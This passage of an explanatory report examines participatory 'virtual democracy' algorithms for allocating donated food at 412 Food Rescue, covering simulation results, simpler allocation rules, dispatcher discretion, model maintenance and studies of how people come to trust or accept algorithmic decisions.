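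The increase does not prove that the new score caused the problem. But participants in the kidney exercise had ranked nearness to the donor last, and difficulty placing organs in the order of the list halted the project. Comparisons between patients show who participants think should come first, but not whether the people who have to offer, transport and accept the organs will be able to follow the list.

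## Testing the algorithm on past cases and putting it to use

Before anyone relies on a virtual vote, its designers can test it on cases that people have already decided. Lee and colleagues did this with 1,760 donations that 169 donors made to 412 Food Rescue between March and August 2018. For each donation, the program counted the votes of all 23 models, using the group weights from the study, and chose a recipient. The researchers compared these choices with the dispatchers' decisions and with random selection.

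Of the 380 eligible recipient organisations, 277 had received at least one donation from the dispatchers. For each donation, the program and the lottery could choose only organisations that had joined by that day, accepted that type of food, and were open for at least two hours between the donation's arrival and 6 pm.

### What the simulation found

| | Algorithm | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 42 | 68 |
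| Median donations per organisation | 4 | 2 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 20 | 59 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 20% | About 5% |
| Median distance | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Median household income of the area served | $40,275 | $42,255 |

The *Gini index* measures inequality. It is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one organisation receives them all. To calculate it, draw two organisations at random many times (the same one may come up twice) and find the average difference between their numbers of donations. Then

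Gini index = 100 × average difference / (2 × average number of donations).

If four organisations receive 0, 1, 2 and 5 donations, the average is 2 and the average difference is also 2, so the index is 50. In Pittsburgh, the average was 4.6 donations per organisation, so an index of 68 means two randomly chosen organisations differed by 6.3 donations on average, and an index of 42 means they differed by 3.9.

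The lottery's index was 32. Most of that is luck, because the index would be about 26 even if every organisation had the same chance of getting each donation. Lee and colleagues suggest that 32 is close to the lowest possible given the opening hours and food types. That seems doubtful, since a program that always chose the eligible organisation with the fewest donations so far would not depend on luck and could probably get a lower index. But the algorithm was not supposed to minimise inequality, as the participants also wanted short drives and priority for poor areas.

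The gains in need and distance were much smaller than the gain in evenness. The published test statistics imply that if we pick one of the algorithm's deliveries and one of the dispatchers' at random, the algorithm's goes to the poorer area about 58% of the time and covers the shorter distance about 53%. The dispatchers' deliveries, much like the lottery's, matched the general mix of recipients, so the dispatchers had not neglected poor areas. But the algorithm sent more food to areas with poverty rates of around 50%.

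The simulation gives some reason to think that a more equitable distribution need not mean the longer drives the charity had feared. Dispatchers who rely on memory can overlook an organisation that is both nearer and needier than the one they call. A program that checks every organisation can find it, so up to a point it can make the distribution more equitable and the drives shorter than the dispatchers do.

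### Would a simpler rule have done as well?

Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with dispatchers because current practice is the usual benchmark for software that carries out a policy. This is the right comparison for a charity deciding whether to replace its current practice. But it can't show that the participants' models caused the improvement, because the algorithm also differed from the dispatchers in searching the whole database for every donation.

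A simple formula written quickly by the designers would also have had the second advantage. Any formula that gives points for the weeks since an organisation's last donation will spread food around, because each delivery moves the recipient down the list. If it also subtracts points for distance and adds some for poverty, it might produce much the same figures as the vote. The researchers could have tested this by running the same 1,760 donations through a formula with equal weights on every feature. They could also have run the donations using only the three employees' models, which would have shown how the other groups' votes changed the results.

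One of the WeBuildAI researchers later helped build a system of the simpler kind. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes software for a programme in Indiana that redirects truckloads of rejected food to food banks. For each truck, the software finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to the destination, then chooses whichever has received less food per food-insecure person in the area it serves.

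The driver never has to travel more than three times the length of the shortest route that passes a food bank. At worst, a driver sent to the food bank nearest the start goes there, comes back, and then makes the direct journey, and each of these three legs is no longer than the shortest route. The researchers prove that no rule can guarantee a lower multiple and still offer a meaningful guarantee of fairness.

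Comparing just two food banks is enough to keep the distribution even. When balls fall into bins at random, the gap between the fullest bin and the average tends to grow as more balls arrive, but it stays small, however many balls there are, if each ball goes into the emptier of two randomly chosen bins. In simulations based on Indiana's food banks, drivers travelled 12% further than their best route on average, and the amounts of food per person became nearly equal.

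This result comes from a different problem, with trucks passing through a state instead of volunteers driving across a city, so it doesn't prove that a simple rule would have matched the vote in Pittsburgh. But it does show that it's possible to distribute food evenly and keep journeys short without preference models. The designers still had to make a value judgment about fairness, which they defined as equal amounts of food for each food-insecure person. Participation might lead to a different definition. To find out whether it produced a better one in Pittsburgh, researchers would have to show stakeholders the cases where the vote and the simple rule disagree, because the simulation didn't measure whether stakeholders would have agreed with the decisions.

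### Refusals and unclaimed trips

The simulation also assumed that an organisation accepts any donation the algorithm offers it, as long as the organisation is open and takes that type of food. This favours the algorithm, because the simulation compared its first choices with the dispatchers' successful ones. The charity's records show where each donation ended up, but a dispatcher may have first called a nearer or poorer organisation that said no.

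Refusals would also make the distribution less even. Suppose a well-staffed pantry accepts 90% of offers and a pantry run by two volunteers accepts 30%. If the program makes ten offers to each, the first gets nine donations and the second gets three.

Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) describes how Feeding America, a large American hunger-relief network, distributed unexpected donations. Its software ranked local agencies and gave each one 90 minutes to respond before moving to the next. It stopped after four rejections, and nearly a quarter of these donations went to waste. Smaller agencies often missed out because nobody was free to check the messages or collect the food. To avoid waste, the software made more offers to agencies that usually accepted, which made the distribution more unequal.

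Researchers from Stanford and Yale interviewed the people involved, then designed a system that makes offers to several agencies at once and gives them 45 minutes to answer. If more than one accepts, the system uses a ranking to choose between them. In simulations covering different conditions and parts of the country, both waste and inequality fell. Feeding America adopted some of the recommendations, including the shorter deadline. A similar simulation for Pittsburgh would need records of refused offers as well as completed deliveries.

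Each delivery is also uncertain because a volunteer has to claim the trip. *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations* describes a model that predicts whether a trip will be claimed, so that dispatchers can plan for backup. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) cites earlier evidence that algorithms for notifying volunteers can leave some areas with much worse results than others. Even if the vote chooses recipients fairly, the food might still not reach some neighbourhoods.

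### What the dispatcher sees

The researchers built the voting program into the database the charity already used to manage its contacts. When a donation comes in, the dispatcher waits about five seconds and then sees the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with three kinds of information about each.

The first is the organisation's Borda score, shown against the highest score it could have received. Suppose 300 organisations are eligible. An organisation that every model ranked first would get 299 points from each of the 100 votes, or 29,900 in total. If an organisation's average position is 10th among the staff's models, 30th among the recipients', 20th among the volunteers' and 40th among the donors', its score is

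46 × 290 + 24 × 270 + 19 × 280 + 11 × 260 = 28,000,

which is 94% of the maximum.

Lee and colleagues say that this score can indicate how much the participants agree. A score close to the maximum does indicate agreement, because few models can have ranked the organisation low. A middling score is ambiguous, because an organisation gets about 75% of the maximum if every model ranks it 76th, but also if three quarters of the votes put it first and the rest put it last.

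The second kind of information, each group's average ranking, helps tell these cases apart when the groups disagree with each other, but it doesn't show disagreement within a group, such as among the volunteers.

The third is a yellow highlight on any feature for which the organisation is in the top 10% of recipients. The researchers present the highlights as the features that led to the recommendation, but the rule for highlighting ignores the models' weights. A pantry in one of the poorest areas would have its poverty rate highlighted even if it was recommended mainly because it is fairly close. An organisation that is fairly good on every feature could come first without any highlights. A more faithful explanation would multiply each feature by the models' weights and show which ones contributed most to the ranking, which is easy with linear models.

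### Who decides when a dispatcher can overrule the vote?

When Kahng and colleagues described the project in 2019, they wanted an algorithm that would make these decisions automatically. The version that the participants tried leaves the final choice to a dispatcher, and nearly all the participants were glad that it does.

The main argument for a human decision is that dispatchers know things that aren't in the database. In *People over algorithms*, Ridge gives examples from food charities. A homeless shelter may be unusually full because of the rain, or the manager of a community centre may be out every Tuesday at 2:30 to collect her daughter from school. A delivery at that time would fail, but no designer would think of making her school run a feature.

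The dispatcher's discretion weakens the claim that the models control the distribution. If all 380 organisations are eligible, the vote narrows them to twelve, and the dispatcher chooses among those. A dispatcher who always picks the most convenient of the twelve can bring back some of the old favouritism. The vote limits this, because receiving food lowers an organisation's ranking in every model that gives weight to the last donation. But the simulated results come from a program that made every decision itself, and nobody knows how they would change if a dispatcher chose from the list.

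Dispatchers might also overrule the vote too rarely. With 100 donations in an eight-hour day, a dispatcher has less than five minutes for each, including the phone calls. A dispatcher that rushed may be tempted to take the first name on the list every time, which would leave no human actually reviewing the algorithm's recommendations.

The charity could find out which of these happens by recording where each chosen organisation ranked on the list, and a short reason whenever the dispatcher skips the first. If most of the reasons concern closed kitchens or full freezers, the program lacks data on them. If dispatchers keep choosing the same few organisations instead of the first, they are probably following habit. Lee and colleagues had participants try the tool on a researcher's laptop in one-hour sessions, which could not produce this kind of evidence.

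### Binding votes and advice

Lee and colleagues distinguish three ways to govern an algorithm. In closed governance, the organisation designs it alone. In mediated participation, stakeholders give their views, perhaps by building models, and the designers decide what to do with them. In direct participation, the stakeholders' models go into the algorithm itself. The food project's ranking uses direct participation, but it is only advice to the dispatcher, who can ignore it when making the final decision.

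Preference models can be useful even if they are never used for voting. When the charity's employees compared their models, they discovered that, although they all followed the same mission, some favoured medium-sized organisations and others favoured large ones. A manager could use this discovery to start a discussion and settle on a common policy. Lee and colleagues also suggest using the models to audit decisions made by other methods. A charity could run the stakeholders' models on its past food allocations and see which group would have objected most often.

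Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberating with AI*, built a web tool for this kind of use. Their team included Lee, who led the food project. People use the tool to create and evaluate machine-learning models, look for strengths and weaknesses in past decisions, and discuss how to make better ones. The researchers tried it on decisions about selecting people, with participants including faculty members, who make such decisions, and people subject to them. In this study, participants used the models to inform their discussions, and people still made the decisions.

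When a model leaves out something important, using it for advice is safer than giving it a binding vote, because people can notice the omission before it affects anyone. A binding vote is harder to ignore, but its mistakes take effect in every case until someone notices them.

Whether the vote is binding or advisory should therefore depend on the decision. A binding vote suits small, frequent and reversible decisions, since nobody has time to discuss each donation and a mistaken delivery can be made up for the following week. When a decision is rare and has serious consequences, such as a new policy for allocating kidneys, the vote should be advisory, because people have time and good reason to discuss the results. According to a summary of Delgado and colleagues' review published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most projects choose advice whatever the decision; the summary calls current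 participatory AI "largely consultative".

### Did the charity ever use the voting models?

There is no public record that 412 Food Rescue ever used the voting models in its daily work. The 2019 paper on WeBuildAI describes putting the system into use as the next step. Kahng's 2021 doctoral thesis repeats this but also refers to an "implemented" system that uses the Borda count. The two statements are compatible if "implemented" means only that the researchers had written working software. The thesis reproduces much of the 2019 text, so it is weak evidence about what happened between 2019 and 2021. In 2024, Mertzanidis and colleagues mentioned the project only as a recommendation system that researchers had developed.

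The charity does use a different tool to find recipients. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, which became available in 2024 as a feature of the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use to run their deliveries. The platform's staff developed the feature after researching, with Lee and a colleague, Jonathan Lynn, which facts matter when choosing a recipient.

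The program first removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food. It then ranks the rest, favouring those that are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while. The dispatcher chooses from the list. The article calls this a "carefully constructed ranking system" and doesn't mention votes or models of individual people.

The present tool also leaves out food insecurity in each postal area, which the research had identified as relevant and the participants wanted included. The platform omitted it because the data were not consistent across the regions it serves. The ranking described in the article therefore depends on distance and the time since the last donation, the two factors that mattered most in the staff's models in Pittsburgh. The result looks more like the staff's policy than the one the four groups voted for, though there is no evidence that anyone meant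 to follow the staff's preferences.

The platform has grown far beyond Pittsburgh, which may be another reason why it has no voting models. In 2023 it distributed food to almost 3,000 organisations. The preferences of 23 people in one city are a weak basis for deciding deliveries in another, so each charity would have to recruit its own participants and spend months building models with them. A ranking that uses data already in the system can be applied everywhere and takes much less effort.

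Ridge reports that organisations in the lowest quarter for deliveries have doubled the number they receive since Suggested Nonprofits began. This suggests that a simple ranking can spread food more widely, although there was no comparison group. Organisations selected because they had a bad period usually do better in the next one anyway, and a doubling can mean that a pantry went from one delivery to two.

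More recent research with the charity covers other parts of its work. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language-model tool that has sorted volunteers' comments since May 2025 and flags donors and recipients that need attention. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes an algorithm for engaging volunteers. No public account from 2026 describes how the charity chooses recipients, so Suggested Nonprofits is the best available guess at what its dispatchers use now.

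### Keeping the models up to date

A charity that adopted a virtual vote would have to maintain it. The open system that Lee and colleagues considered would also let people improve their models by answering more questions. They don't describe how it would work, but the main tasks are fairly clear.

Models need regular tests against new answers. Suppose a model used to predict 83% of a volunteer's choices, and a year later it predicts only 35 of 50 new ones (70%). If nothing had changed, a result that bad would occur about once in 60 tests, so the charity should ask the volunteer what has changed and refit the model. Kahng suggests letting people mark a preference as strong or weak, or say they are indifferent, which could make each new round of questions less tiring and more informative.

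The charity also needs a rule for people who leave. If one of the three employees in Pittsburgh resigns and the charity deletes their model, each of the other two goes from about 15 votes to 23. If it keeps the model, the former employee still influences deliveries for years, although their knowledge of the operation goes out of date. A model could expire after a fixed period unless the person renews it, and the charity could then recruit a replacement from the same group.

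Some new participants may hold opinions that others find unacceptable, such as wanting to exclude a certain kind of client. Lee and colleagues propose limiting the vote to policies that people can justify by principles everyone accepts, but don't say who would set the limits. They also suggest judging new models by how much time people spend on them and how well the models predict their answers. The second test would need care, because a thoughtful person whose views don't fit a linear formula would fail it.

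Adding a feature takes more work than any other change. If the charity began to record how many of a pantry's clients go hungry, the old models would have no weight for it. The designers couldn't just add a weight, because some participants may have favoured poor neighbourhoods as a sign of hungry clients, and their models would then count hunger twice. Every participant would have to answer new comparisons that include the feature.

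Designers can avoid this by turning practical requirements, such as having a refrigerator, into filters that apply before the vote. But a filter can exclude an organisation completely, and it is only as reliable as the records it uses. Before introducing Suggested Nonprofits, Food Rescue Hero spent months identifying missing information about recipients so that its partner charities could fill the gaps. It also let each charity decide whether organisations with missing data should still be suggested. If a charity decides against it, a small pantry that never reported its storage space will not be suggested, even if every voter would have ranked it first.

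## Finding out whether participants trust the result

A virtual vote can distribute food more evenly and still fail if people don't trust it. 412 Food Rescue can't order volunteers to drive or pantries to accept deliveries. Lee and colleagues warn that people may challenge or reject an algorithm they distrust.

A volunteer may trust that their model represents them, that the combined vote is fair, or that the charity means well. They may believe all of this and still refuse to accept a decision that goes against them. Yet studies of automated decisions often define trust incompletely or not at all, and have no standard way to measure it, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes.

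### What the participants in Pittsburgh said

In a final session, the 15 participants who stayed to the end compared their own models with each group's average model, chose recipients with the dispatcher's tool, and talked for half an hour about the algorithm and the charity.

Participants had the firmest basis for trusting their own models, because they had seen where the models matched their own answers and where they didn't. V1 had doubted that an algorithm could help with such a complex decision, but "wholeheartedly" trusted it after seeing the work that went into the two models and how they performed. D2, who manages a school's dining service, considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that a pantry worker who has never met them can't share.

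All 15 participants said that the algorithm seemed fairer and that they trusted it more because the charity cared about fairness, was open to new ideas and included several groups. Six said that participation made the algorithm reflect more than the assumptions of the charity and the developers. R1, a human services manager, thought that only an average of everyone's views could be fair, because people at other organisations have different experiences.

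The Borda count was popular too. Five participants liked that it gives every recipient a score, and one of the charity's employees felt this captured her thinking better than counting only first choices. Four considered it democratic, although the researchers had avoided that word. But three had trouble thinking of an alternative, and R2 said he was "okay with it" for that reason. D4, a grocery store manager, compared it to the way some Californian cities elect their mayors. He presumably meant ranked-choice voting, which eliminates candidates one by one instead of adding up points and can produce a different winner. Participants seem to have liked the idea of counting everyone's full ranking more than the Borda count itself. Lee and colleagues don't report showing them a case in which the option most voters rank first loses under the Borda count, which would have been a harder test.

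Eight participants became more sympathetic towards the charity, four of them because they had found out how difficult the decisions are. Four also felt more motivated to work with the charity, for instance by volunteering more or accepting more donations.

Most reactions to other people's models were positive. Eight participants were reassured that everyone shared the same basic principles, such as putting poorer areas first, and three were pleased to see differences. R1 noticed that her model resembled a "business model" because it weighted travel time so heavily, while the other models seemed more altruistic.

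V6, a volunteer in her twenties, cared most about food access, income and poverty. When she saw that the staff's models gave these factors little weight, she concluded that the staff believed in different principles, and her trust in the charity fell. She had put a lot of effort into her own model and couldn't tell whether the other participants had been as careful. But she still trusted the algorithm, and she called it fair because people had created it together, though she was glad that a person would make the final decision. She hoped that the staff would reconsider when the tool showed them how their rankings differed from the volunteers'. She was also one of the people who said they might volunteer more.

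If the researchers had asked V6 only whether she trusted the system, they would have missed most of this. Her doubts were reasonable, since some of the others had spent only an hour on their models and the staff did have different priorities. Some loss of trust is appropriate when openness reveals a real disagreement, and a charity that hid the models to prevent that loss would deserve less trust.

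Nobody in Pittsburgh had to accept an unwelcome decision, because no pantry lost a delivery as a result of these trials.

### Why the interviews are weak evidence

The interviews don't include the eight people who dropped out. They may have been less enthusiastic than those who stayed, because people who find a project worthwhile are probably more likely to make time for it.

The study also had no comparison group. University researchers spent a year asking the participants for their opinions and taking the answers seriously, which might have made people feel better about the charity even if no model had voted. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have held the same number of conversations with another group without building models.

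The team that built the system also did the interviews. Someone like D2, who had come to trust the researchers, might hesitate to criticise their work in front of them. Lee and colleagues caution against treating their counts as precise measures of opinion. They planned to study stakeholders' satisfaction and behaviour once the system was in use.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews about kidney allocation with 20 people who hadn't helped to build any system. At the end, the interviewers asked each participant whether AI could help medical professionals allocate kidneys. Thirteen thought it could be useful, but 17 urged caution and wanted substantial human oversight. Some hoped AI would be impartial or would filter patients by criteria experts had chosen. One said that following a fair program would spare them from feeling guilty. Others worried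 about errors, bias against marginalised groups and a lack of empathy.

The interviewers asked about AI in general, not virtual democracy, but the answers suggest that preference models would reassure some people and disappoint others. One participant worried that AI systems "don't think like me", which a model of that person's own preferences is meant to address. But three participants wanted AI to be more objective than they were, for example because being a parent made them favour patients with dependents. An accurate model of their preferences would reproduce such biases.

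### Does a fair procedure make losing acceptable?

Experiments can show how people react when a decision goes against them, which interviews with satisfied participants can't. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk about an algorithm that supposedly awarded a qualification giving access to better-paid tasks. The workers read how the algorithm was developed and how often it made mistakes about different groups. The researchers then randomly told each worker that they had passed or failed.

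Workers who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.04 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who passed. Even workers who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they failed. Evidence of bias, such as error rates of 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, lowered the ratings by only 0.41 points. Workers who passed under a biased algorithm therefore tended to rate it as fairer than workers who failed under an unbiased algorithm rated theirs.

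The procedure mattered even less. The descriptions varied in who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or experts' rules, how much the organisation published about it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions, but together these differences explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. They mattered more in combination with bias, which lowered ratings by about one point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own staff had.

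This is discouraging for a charity that hopes to win over non-participants by describing its participatory process. Like the workers, most non-participants would learn about the process from a short description and judge it after finding out whether they had received any food. But none of the descriptions told workers that people like them had helped to design the algorithm, so participation might have a larger effect than the features Wang and colleagues tested.

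A more recent experiment is closer to virtual democracy and more encouraging. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied what political scientists call *losers' consent*, when people who don't get the result they wanted still accept it as legitimate. They recruited 181 people through Prolific and showed them decisions on three work-related policies, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Every decision went against the participant's stated preference.

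The researchers independently varied whether participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions, and whether they explored a chart of other people's views. The chart placed each interviewed person according to a language model's prediction of how strongly they would support the policy. Viewers could listen to people describing their experiences, and had to look at three people with different views before continuing. Viewers who had been interviewed could also see and correct their own position.

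People who used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate, reported more trust, and thought of others as more rational and worthy of respect. But they didn't consistently become more curious about other people or more willing to talk to them, because seeing the differences sometimes emphasised the divisions. V6 had a similar reaction to the staff's models.

This matters for people who never took part, because the design included viewers who had not been interviewed. A pantry whose workers never built a model could still look at the voters' reasons. With the participants' permission, the charity could show some of the explanations the researchers recorded in Pittsburgh to organisations that missed out on a donation. However, the participants in the experiment lost nothing when a decision went against them, so a pantry that needs the food may be less willing to accept the result.

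### Explanations and control

Explaining an algorithm doesn't always make it seem fairer. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), 71 people in 23 groups shared snacks and drinks that they could take home. Everyone told a program how much they wanted each item, and the program divided the items. The participants rated the fairness of the result after seeing it, again after an explanation, and again after a chance to change it.

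Explaining the program's rules did little on its own. The researchers then showed everyone's preferences beside the items each person had received. Some people realised the division was more even than it looked, but others discovered it was less even, including people who had been content with their own share until they saw how little someone else got. The same could happen if a charity published its voting results. A pantry worker who assumed every organisation was receiving about the same amount might learn that the amounts differed.

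Participants found the result fairer once they could change it, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. Many people tried other divisions and found nothing better. But this stage always came last and included a group discussion, and many participants valued being heard. The improvement may therefore have come from the discussion rather than from being able to change the result.

The experiment also revealed a risk of asking people for their preferences. Twelve participants blamed bad results on the people who had entered the preferences, not on the program. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault." A pantry worker in Pittsburgh whose organisation rarely receives food might likewise be told that their own model took part in the vote, although it has only three of the 100 votes.

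*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) measured people's willingness to rely on an algorithm by whether they chose to use it. Participants predicted school students' scores on a maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, 32% chose the model when they had to use its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

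The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second study with 816 people, 71% chose the model when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by only two, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust it at all. The effect also lasted beyond the first round of predictions. In a third study, participants saw how far the predictions had missed before choosing a method for the next round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

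This is encouraging for a charity, because dispatchers who can choose among twelve organisations will probably be more willing to use the algorithm than those who must accept its first choice. But if so little control is enough, an organisation could also gain acceptance for its algorithm by offering people control that changes almost nothing. Sloane and colleagues' warning about participation-washing applies here, because people's satisfaction doesn't show that they have real influence.

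The participants in both experiments also controlled the results. In Pittsburgh, the dispatcher has that control, not the pantries. Research is divided on whether people find a procedure fairer when another person has that control. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), people judged procedures without knowing the outcomes. They rated algorithms combined with a high degree of human involvement as fairest and fully automated decisions as least fair. When a human was nominally in charge but mostly followed the algorithm, they rated the procedure about as fair as a purely human decision. But *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness. In that experiment, the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer.

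The charity could give everyone the right to object, including people who have never built a model. A pantry that hasn't received food for two months could ask why, correct its opening hours or storage details, and have a staff member review its case. This would cost much less than a year of interviews and could fix data errors that the models can't detect.

### How to measure trust in a virtual vote

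A charity that wanted better evidence could ask a few separate questions before and after it introduces the vote. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes a survey in which people separately rated an algorithm's fairness, their trust in it and their support for it. The trust question was based on the idea that trusting a decision-maker means being willing to be subject to its decisions. For a virtual vote, the questions might be as follows.

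| Kind of trust | Statement to rate from 1 to 7 | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | "My model ranks organisations as I would." | The model's accuracy on the person's new answers |
| In the vote | "This way of combining people's views is fair." | The same person's rating of a simple rule or a lottery |
| In the charity | "The charity tries to treat everyone fairly." | The answer before the project, and again after seeing the staff's models |
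| In an unwelcome decision | "I accept this decision", about a real donation that went elsewhere | Whether the person objects, refuses later requests or leaves |

People who volunteer to build a model may trust the charity more from the start, so the charity should draw lots among applicants. Half could build models now and the other half a few months later. Until then, the second half would show how views change without participation. With enough applicants, a third group could answer the same comparisons knowing that their models won't vote yet. This would show whether people respond to having a vote or only to thinking about the problem.

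In this invented example, organisations that receive food from a charity rate the fairness of the vote. Winners now receive more food than before, and losers receive less. The charity can't choose the losers at random, but it can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who won | 4.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Non-participants who won | 4.5 | 5.2 | +0.7 |
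| Participants who lost | 4.5 | 4.3 | −0.2 |
| Non-participants who lost | 4.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |

To find the effect of participation, we subtract the non-participants' change from the participants'. This gives 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 points among winners and −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8 points among losers. Participation would therefore have softened the disappointment of losing. If the charity interviewed only participants afterwards, it would find an average rating of 4.9 and might conclude that all was well, because it would miss the non-participants who lost and had become most dissatisfied.

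In Pittsburgh, some of the losers would be easy to find, because the simulated vote gave the organisation that had received the most donations at least 39 fewer.

The charity could detect a large effect with a manageable number of people. If ratings vary as much as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, about 35 people in each group would give the charity an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point. Detecting half a point would take about 140 in each group. To find out whether participation affects winners and losers differently, the charity would need about four times as many people as it would to detect a simple difference of the same size between two groups.

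Someone other than the system's designers should collect the answers, and respondents should be able to stay anonymous. The survey should include people who drop out and clients of the pantries. The clients could answer a few short questions while they wait for food. The charity should repeat the survey after several months of real deliveries, when people have had time to experience both good and bad results.
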